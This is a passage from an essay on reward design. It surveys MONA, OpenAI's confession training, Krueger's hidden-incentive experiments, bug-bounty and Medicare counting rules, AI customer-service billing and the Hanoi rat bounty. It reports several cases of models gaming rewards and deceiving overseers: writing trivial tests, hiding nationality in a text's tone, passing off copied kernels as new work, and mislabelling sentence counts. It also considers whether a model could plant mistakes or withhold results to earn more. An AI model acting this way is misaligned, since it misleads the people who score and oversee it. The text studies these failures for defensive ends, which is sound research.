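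Crediting the first attempt with S₀ alone would make every deliberate error lower its reward. When Tian and colleagues tried this, the model's first programs rendered slightly more often after 50 training steps, but its revisions had almost no effect. When the first attempt was credited with the final score, the revisions brought a substantially larger improvement. Giving the first attempt no credit for the final score therefore seems to keep the model from learning to write first programs that it can improve.

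Changing the revision's credit from S₁ − S₀ to S₁ caused a more serious failure. From step 26, the model wrote much longer programs that mostly failed to run, whichever credit the first attempt received. Tian and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and one drawing language, and they don't claim that the failure would appear elsewhere.

### Using approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further and remove all later rewards from the credit for an action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent still needs some reason to do useful preparatory work, so an overseer scores each action by how helpful it is likely to be later. The credit for action i is

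immediate reward + approval

The overseer must predict the benefit without waiting for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence only the current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also gives it an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. The proof concerns the incentives that training creates. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

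In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the program's score depended on how many of these tests it passed. Easy tests therefore raised the program's score, much as a poor first draft makes an improvement look larger.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, including sets in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs did better on the researchers' tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score counted towards the reward for writing the tests.

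The setting was artificial in that the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They did so because its ordinary performance left too little room for training to improve it. They believe these instructions affected how the model explored and learned.

An agent trained with MONA may miss a good strategy because the overseer doesn't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits within a single action. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

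The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. The researchers tested this with a model that rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. In one version, they based approval of the rewritten text on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text, and the fixed copy responded to it. Basing a bug-fixing agent's approval on the week's final points would likewise reward delay again.

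Shortening the horizon, without cutting it to a single action, may be enough to prevent such exploits. In a simulated grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could block the camera, push in two boxes and earn 2 points. It was more likely to learn this when training counted rewards from further ahead. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with considerable inaccuracy, it performed well without the exploit at some horizons.

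### Rewarding a confession separately

A reward for admitting faults raises the same problem as a reward for repairing them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user and is then asked for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and judges whether it followed each one. A separate scorer rewards the confession for accuracy and completeness. That reward never counts towards the answer, so an admission cannot change the answer's score.

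Suppose a good answer earns 10 points and a faulty one earns 6, while an accurate report of a good answer earns 2 and an honest admission of a fault earns 8. If training added these rewards together, a good answer would earn 12 and a faulty one 14. With separate rewards, training compares 10 with 6 and favours the good answer. OpenAI's scorer rewards accuracy in general, so an accurate report of a good answer may earn as much as an admission, but separate rewards favour the good answer either way.

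OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it misbehave. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. From OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

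The figure also doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. The separate reward gave it no reason to misbehave just so it could confess, but the false labels may still have benefited it if they misled whoever scored the letter.

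Another experiment separates these two incentives. OpenAI used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained increasingly exploited this scorer in its answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI concludes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

The separation also depends on what developers do with the confessions. If they lower the score of any answer whose confession reports a fault, training encourages the model to hide its faults. Removing those answers from later training data may have a similar effect from one round of training to the next.

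### Can rewards link one episode to another?

Many methods train a model on one response at a time, using the earlier conversation only as context. Rewarding the correction of a mistake then makes the model more likely to produce the correction, but doesn't reinforce the earlier mistake. According to one hypothesis, which its author calls unproven, a model could still learn to plant mistakes if a second process acts on the results of training.

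A developer might train many models and discard the worst after each stage. A model that made simple mistakes early on would have more to correct later, and if corrections earned enough reward, the developer would keep it. Using a model's own conversations as prompts for the next round of training could have a similar effect. A model that tended to make and correct small mistakes would put more mistakes into those prompts, which would give it more chances to earn the reward.

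On this second route, training reinforces the habit only if enough conversations already contain a mistake. Suppose a careful model earns 9 points in every conversation, while a model that plants and repairs mistakes earns 8 in a conversation without an earlier mistake and 10 in one with a mistake. The second model earns more on average only if more than half of the conversations contain a mistake. If only a quarter do, training makes the habit rarer, and the next set of prompts contains fewer mistakes. The habit also gains no advantage if the careful model repairs mistakes just as well.

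*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the general idea with much simpler learners. It calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough training. An incentive is hidden if it is present but the learner behaves as if it weren't.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it one point on the next step. Under the condition for errors (c = 0.5, b = 1, k = 1), cooperating is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to zero, so the agent should never have learned to cooperate, and with a basic learning method it almost never did.

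The result changed when Krueger and colleagues trained a population of agents and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the highest-scoring fifth. Agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. Each agent's own training still ignored later rewards, but the selection between agents took them into account. Another outer method adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over a set number of steps, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one.

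Selection between agents wasn't always necessary. Q-learning, a different method that estimates the value of each action, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even with γ at zero and no outer process. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when its reward was higher. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 points per step, while one that keeps defecting loses half a point. Q-learning could therefore attribute the previous action's benefit to the current one.

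The same mistake could reward withholding even if each week is a separate episode. Suppose an agent finishes one bug fix each week, and a fix earns 10 points, or 12 if the bug has been open for more than a week. An agent that always holds its fix until the next week earns 12 points a week, while one that always discloses at once earns 10. Waiting looks better, although in any given week the agent would earn 10 more points by disclosing its new fix along with the held-over one. A developer can avoid this error by comparing several attempts that start with the same held-over fix.

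Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward in one step to gain more later, the gain goes to the next learner in that copy. For bug-fixing agents, the equivalent would be to move each one to a new project on Monday, so that another agent collects the points for any fix it held back.

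Swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of the simple tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where a learner could predict clicks more easily by changing what its users liked. There, selection between learners raised accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests more.

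In these experiments, an outer process revealed incentives that the inner training ignored, which supports the step in the hypothesis that seems least intuitive. They don't show that language models plant mistakes, because the learners were small and none earned a reward for corrections. The hypothesis also requires the outer process to favour models that collect rewards for corrections. If a developer selects models by the accuracy of their first answers, planting mistakes makes a model less likely to be selected.

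ScRPO would be convenient for testing the effect in language models, because its pool carries errors from one stage to the next. A researcher could train several copies, repeatedly keep those with the highest reward in the correction stage, and check whether their first answers contained more errors that were easy to fix. Comparing them with a second group, selected by first-answer accuracy, would show whether selecting for correction reward caused the change.

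### Choosing an exploit without training on it

All these methods limit what training reinforces, so they may not stop a model that understands the scoring rule and works out an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. If a model has acquired a lasting "character" from other training, it may pursue exploits that its current rewards do not encourage.

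A model that generally tries to raise its score might use these exploits, but evidence of score-seeking is not evidence that it does. In METR's 2025 example, a script replaced the real evaluator, which is tampering. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, smaller models asked to write kernels often copied the PyTorch version they were supposed to replace. Even the stronger model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the slow ones in PyTorch. These kernels presented existing code as new work, which is closer to faking a result than to splitting or delaying one.

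The copying also appeared during training that rewarded it. Baronio and colleagues suggest that when the task was too hard for the model, copied kernels were probably the only ones that earned any reward, so training reinforced the copying.

Two cases from earlier sections come closer to a choice. The Claude agent added easy tests for its compiler, and o3 gave wrong answers in the chemistry test. In both cases, the behaviour seems to have depended on a rule the model had read, although earlier training may have taught the models to respond to such rules. Neither model withheld a finished result to earn more for it later or made an error to be rewarded for fixing it.

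A direct test could use the bug-fixing scheme from the first section. A researcher would give a model six finished fixes, tell it that it will probably finish four more next week, and let it decide when to submit each one. The researcher would tell some copies that five fixes in a week earn a bonus, and others that every fix earns the same amount. The model must not have trained on either scheme. If it holds back the sixth fix only when there is a bonus, it is responding to the rule it was given.

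The researcher could then change the bonus threshold from five fixes to six. A model trained into the habit of holding back the sixth fix would probably keep doing so, even though this now loses the first week's bonus, while a model that works out its best schedule from the rule would submit all six. Limiting how far back rewards count might prevent the habit from forming, but it would not remove the second model's reason to hold back a fix under the original rule.

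## How do written rules settle what counts as one result, when it happened and who caused it?

A flat price per bug fix removes the reason to hold a fix back, and a charge for lost progress removes the reason to break things and then repair them. Both work only if the payer can count the fixes, date them and find out who caused the faults. Bug bounty programs, health insurers and sellers of customer-service software have written rules for settling these questions, and some of those rules create new incentives.

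### When are ten reports one bug?

Companies run bug bounties to pay outside researchers for reporting security faults. If a researcher finds the same kind of fault on ten pages of a website, the company has to decide whether to pay ten bounties or one. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a guide from a firm that runs bounties for other companies, bases the decision on the repair: "Touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug." If repairing one fault also removes another, the later report is a duplicate and earns nothing, but the company owes another bounty if it has to change its code again.

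Ten places where an attacker can slip commands into a database usually need ten repairs, so reporting them earns ten bounties. If fifteen pages that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser share three faulty functions, reporting them earns three. If an application has no protection against forged requests, one change may protect all 50 of its pages, and only the first report earns a bounty. But if 45 of the pages already had the protection, each of the other five would count separately.

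The company chooses the repair, however, and a quick repair can make ten faults look like one. For example, the company could set a firewall to reject the characters that all ten database attacks need. Bugcrowd doesn't accept this as a single repair, because the faults remain in the code and researchers often find ways around such filters. HackerOne, another bounty firm, requires in its *Detailed Platform Standards* that the company pay the same bounty again if a researcher gets past the firewall rule after the company has marked the report as resolved.

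HackerOne counts differently from Bugcrowd when one flaw runs through a whole system. It normally pays in full for the first three reports and may add a single bonus for the rest. In its examples, four unprotected parameters in a large application earn four bounties, because each needs its own change and the researcher had to hunt for them. Seven in a small application earn three bounties and a bonus. A flaw that one change would repair earns one bounty under Bugcrowd's test but can earn three under HackerOne's, so researchers can still earn more from HackerOne by splitting a report, up to a limit.

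Yahoo's *Policy Update* (2018) gave researchers a reason to combine reports of the same bug instead of splitting them. Researchers earned an extra 10% of the bounty for each additional server they added to an existing report before Yahoo had assessed it. They earned nothing for reporting another server separately while Yahoo was working on the repair. A researcher who found a bug on ten servers would therefore earn 1.9 bounties by combining them in one report, compared with one bounty for ten separate reports.

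HackerOne's rule that a bypass earns a new bounty also gives researchers a reason to wait. Someone who knows two ways to exploit a fault could report one, let the company block it, and then report the other. At $1,000 per bounty, they would earn $2,000, while reporting both at once would earn $1,000 and perhaps a bonus. HackerOne says that researchers "must not attempt to stockpile bypasses", and DoorDash's bounty has a similar rule. But a company can't easily tell whether a researcher already knew the second method or found it later. A generous bonus for reporting everything at once may work better than the ban.

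### Medicare's table of pairs

Medicare, the US insurance programme whose hospital payments produced the "magic day", needs a test it can apply without investigating each claim. Doctors report their work in codes, and each code has its own price. *Bundling Edits*, a policy from the private insurer Regence, defines "unbundling" as using several codes for a procedure that one code adequately describes.

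The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lists pairs of codes that providers generally should not report together (*Medicaid NCCI Policy Manual*, 2026). If a claim for one patient on one day contains both codes, Medicare normally pays for only one. For example, anyone who gives an anaesthetic has to monitor the patient, so the price of the anaesthetic already covers routine monitoring. CMS's *Medicare NCCI Correspondence Language Manual* (2026) lists this as one of 14 grounds for pairing codes.

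Medicare also limits how many units of the same code a provider can report for one patient in one day. CMS's *NCCI Medicare Policy Manual* (2026) defines the limit as the maximum number of units reported on "the vast majority of appropriately reported claims", so a claim above it is unusual but not necessarily wrong.

Under a bounty programme's rules, whether two faults count as one depends on whether they share a repair, and someone may have to read the source code to find out. Medicare's computers only look up two billing codes, which is fast because CMS worked out the answers in advance. But the general answer may be wrong for a particular patient, since a surgeon may have performed two separate procedures on different parts of the body.

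Providers can then declare that the services were separate by adding a modifier, a two-character code. This makes the rule fairer but weaker, since Medicare must rely on the provider's declaration until someone checks the medical record. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, ignores these modifiers for certain codes, according to its *National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI)*.

The pairs apply to services on the same date. A provider may therefore avoid the rule by spreading the work over two days, so a rule against splitting can give providers a reason to move results.

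### Which period does a result belong to?

Accountants use the term "cut-off" for the rule that assigns a sale to a period. Under current US and international standards, a company records revenue when the customer gains control of the goods or service, whatever the date on the invoice. If control passes on delivery, goods that arrive on 2 January count in the new year even if the company sent the invoice on 30 December. To check this, auditors compare sales records from the days around the year end with delivery documents.

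A cut-off rule catches false dates but not real changes in timing. If a salesperson persuades a customer to accept delivery in December instead of January, the sale belongs in December. To prevent such moves, the payer can date results by an event that the agent doesn't control.

According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, each monthly bill for Fin, its customer-service agent, covers the conversations that started in that month, and the person seeking help usually decides when to start one. The date matters because the basic plan costs $49 a month and includes 50 outcomes, each additional outcome costs $0.99, and unused outcomes expire. If Fin achieves 40 outcomes in one month and 60 in the next, the business using it pays for ten extra. If Intercom could shift ten outcomes from the first month to the second, the business would pay for 20 extra, or $9.90 more. Delaying Fin's answers wouldn't produce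 this gain, because the conversations would keep their original starting dates.

A payer could likewise count each bug fix in the week it assigned the bug. If it assigned five bugs in each of two weeks and the agent fixed all ten, the agent would earn both weekly bonuses whether or not it held back a fix. The payer would also need a deadline or a small charge for lateness, since the agent would no longer lose anything by waiting.

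### How long should a payer hold a reward back?

Some results look sound on delivery but fail later. The payer can hold back the reward until the risk of failure has passed, or pay at once and reclaim the reward if the result fails. Mage One, for example, pays a bounty only after it has confirmed the bug and released a patch.

Suppose a careful bug fix takes 4 points' worth of effort, while a quick one takes 1 but breaks after three weeks. Each earns 10 points. An agent that receives the points on delivery gains 9 from the quick fix and 6 from the careful one, so it chooses the quick one. The table shows what the agent gains if the payer holds back the whole reward and points lose 10% of their value for each week of waiting. It assumes users take up to a week to notice and report the failure.

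| Hold-back | Careful fix | Quick fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Two weeks | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Three weeks | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Four weeks | 2.6 | −1.0 |

The three-week hold-back fails because the payer releases the reward before anyone has reported the fault. The hold-back has to cover the time until the fix breaks plus the time until the payer finds out, which is four weeks in this case. A shorter hold-back lowers both rewards without changing the agent's choice.

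The payer needs to hold back only part of the reward. The quick fix saves 3 points of effort, so the part at risk must be worth more than 3 points today. Paying 5.4 points on delivery and 4.6 after four weeks is just enough. If a fifth of the failures went unreported, the payer would have to hold back about 5.8 points.

Reclaiming the reward after four weeks has the same effect on the choice as holding it back for four weeks. The careful fix gains 6 points and the quick one 2.4, a difference of about 3.6 in both cases. But the payer can reclaim a reward only if the agent still has something to take. The payer must also treat the repair of a failed fix as part of the original job. Otherwise the agent could keep its first 10 points and earn 10 more for the repair, and the hold-back would achieve nothing.

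Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to reclaim executives' bonuses that depended on figures the company later had to correct. The rule covers bonuses from the previous three years. It doesn't cover a manager who moves earnings between years by legitimate means, such as choosing when to make a delivery, because the company then has nothing to correct.

To count a late failure against the original fix when training an AI system this way, a developer would have to store the agent's attempt, wait four weeks, and then train the model on it with the final verdict as the reward. By then, the model may have changed so much that it learns less from the old attempt.

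### AI agents paid for each resolved case

Customers often leave without saying whether an AI agent's answer helped. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* claims that Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue. Intercom's own terms also count a resolution if the customer stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, though silence after a clarifying question doesn't count.

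Waiting longer before counting a result filters out some failures. Gorgias counts an interaction as automated only if the customer needs no human agent within 72 hours. But if an AI agent wrongly promises that a refund will arrive in five days, the customer will discover the error after the 72 hours. Whether the interaction still counts then depends on the contract.

Suppose the customer returns on the sixth day and the agent gives a second answer that solves the problem. If the customer uses the same conversation, Intercom drops the first charge and the case costs $0.99 in total. At HubSpot, complaints and requests for a human no longer change a resolution's status after 72 hours. If the customer replies in an email thread after that, a second resolution uses more credits. Resolve247's *HubSpot AI Pricing Explained* (2026) puts HubSpot's price since April 2026 at $0.50 per resolved conversation,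 so this case costs $1.00. SparrowDesk treats a reply after 24 hours as a new conversation, so the two resolutions cost $0.70 each, or $1.40 in total.

Under the HubSpot and SparrowDesk rules, the seller earns more from a poor answer that keeps the customer quiet for long enough than from a good one. This gives the seller an incentive to induce errors, although the terms are no evidence that either company does so, and a seller whose agent gives bad answers may lose business. Intercom's cancellation rule removes most of the gain, but only if the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer opens a new one, both conversations could count.

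The definition of a conversation also determines whether a vendor earns more when a case is split. Intercom charges once per conversation, so it would earn more if customers asked each question in a separate conversation. Under the earlier definition in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices count as separate interactions. A customer who asks about a refund by chat and again by email could therefore generate two resolutions.

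In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a customer complained about paying for conversations that people had left. By the customer's count, these made up about 60% of the "automated resolutions". Some of those people may have got what they needed, so the figure doesn't measure how many answers failed.

Since May 2026, Zendesk has separated the two groups more clearly. After 72 hours of silence, a language model evaluates from the conversation whether the agent satisfied the request. If so, the case is a "verified resolution" and counts against the customer's allowance; otherwise it is a "contained resolution" and doesn't count. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* also requires a judge model to confirm the resolution.

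A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether a refund arrived. The seller also runs the judge and earns more when the judge approves more cases. A customer could test the judge by comparing a sample of its verdicts with records the seller doesn't control, such as bank transfers.

### Who caused the fault?

A payer who rewards repairs needs to know where the faults came from. Some software bounty programs don't pay anyone who wrote or reviewed the faulty code. Some also exclude code that is only a few days old, mainly to give the developers' own tests time to find new faults. This exclusion stops someone from planting a bug and collecting a reward for it the next day, but they can wait until the code is old enough. An author can also get around the ban by telling a friend about the bug.

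The French authorities in colonial Hanoi made no such checks when they paid for rats in 1902. They feared that plague would arrive from China, and rats were thriving in the city's new sewers. The historian Michael Vann describes what happened in interviews with Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, and Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. After sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, officials offered the public a bounty of about a penny for each one. The officials accepted tails as proof because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall.

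Reported kills rose from a few hundred a day to a peak of more than 20,000 in one day. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed. Officials also found rat farms in nearby villages and a network smuggling rats in from all over northern Vietnam.

A tail didn't prove that the rat was dead, that it came from Hanoi, or that it would have existed without the bounty. Demanding whole carcasses would have stopped people from releasing the rats, but not from farming or smuggling them. To prevent that, officials would have had to check where each rat came from.

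Vann began with about a hundred daily forms found by chance in the colonial archives. They listed the number of rats killed without explanation, and he pieced together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. The farming is therefore well documented, but officials counted tails, so the daily totals can't show how many rats died or how many came from farms.

The more famous cobra story has much weaker support. In the usual version, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred them for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments ended. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it through newspapers and government records and finds no prosecution and no contemporary account of a breeding operation.

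The rumour that people bred snakes for rewards dates back to at least 1873. Madras paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in about a year before cutting its reward that May. In September, a newspaper mentioned an allegation of breeding but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1877, the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards, saying they would encourage breeding, but it cited no cases. Ten years later, naturalists told it that breeding was highly improbable. The society isn't a neutral source, because it campaigns to protect snakes and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect". Its failure to find a case also doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra.

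The naturalists did describe a smaller exploit, in which they saw little harm. People sometimes collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, and may occasionally have kept pregnant vipers until they gave birth. Waiting for the birth would earn a reward for each of the young as well as the one for the mother.

### When results arrive faster than people can inspect them

An AI agent may deliver thousands of bug fixes or resolved cases a day, too many for a person to investigate each one. Medicare's method can handle that volume because a computer can look up codes as fast as they arrive. But the method needs a list of known types of result, and nobody has written one for new kinds of work.

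A payer can partly automate Bugcrowd's test by keeping a small program that reproduces each reported bug. After applying a fix for one bug, the payer runs all the programs again. Any other bugs that have disappeared are probably duplicates. The payer would have to switch off firewalls and similar filters during this test, because they could block several separate bugs at once and make them look like duplicates.

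It can also discourage an agent from submitting many weak claims. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* warns researchers that too many invalid reports may reduce the payouts for their valid ones.

To detect withholding, the payer needs to record when a result was ready as well as when the agent delivered it. If a fix passed every test at 3 p.m. on Friday and the agent submitted it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the gap is 66 hours. One such gap is weak evidence, because the agent may have been checking its work. Gaps that appear mainly in weeks when the agent has already earned its bonus are much stronger evidence. The payer's own servers should run the tests and record the times, so that the agent can't change them. Even then, an agent could hide a finished fix by putting off the last test.

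The log should also link every result to the request behind it, so that a chat and an email about the same refund appear as one case. It has to show which agent wrote each line of code and when, so that the payer can establish cause. If one copy of a model plants a bug and another copy repairs it, the second copy's record will show only the repair. The payer would therefore have to treat copies working for the same operator as one claimant, just as a bounty would have to treat a bug's author and a friend who helps claim the reward as one.

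People can then audit a random sample. Robylon (2026), a seller of customer-service agents, advises companies to read the last few messages of randomly chosen resolutions each month and compare the billed total with the number of reopened cases. If 12 of 100 audited cases were unresolved, the true share is probably between 7% and 20%. This range is almost the same whether the agent handled 10,000 cases or a million, so the payer can measure a common failure without auditing more cases as the volume grows.

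Deterring an exploit is harder, because deterrence depends on the chance of catching each case. Suppose a planted error gains the agent 5 points and an auditor recognises 80% of the planted errors in the results it checks. If the payer audits 5% of the results, it catches 4% of the planted errors, and the penalty must be more than 125 points to make them unprofitable. If it audits 100 results out of a million, the penalty must be more than 62,500 points. The model would also receive such a penalty so rarely in training that it might never learn to avoid it.

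The payer can avoid this problem by applying the sample's failure rate to all the results. If 12% of the audited results fail, it pays 12% less for the whole batch. Each bad result then reduces the agent's pay by one reward on average, however small the sample, as long as the auditors recognise every failure. But the deduction in any one month depends partly on luck, and it varies more when the sample is small.

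Auditors who examine results one at a time would miss most withholding and splitting, because each piece of work is sound. They would need to sample whole histories, following a bug from the change that caused it through every patch to the final release.
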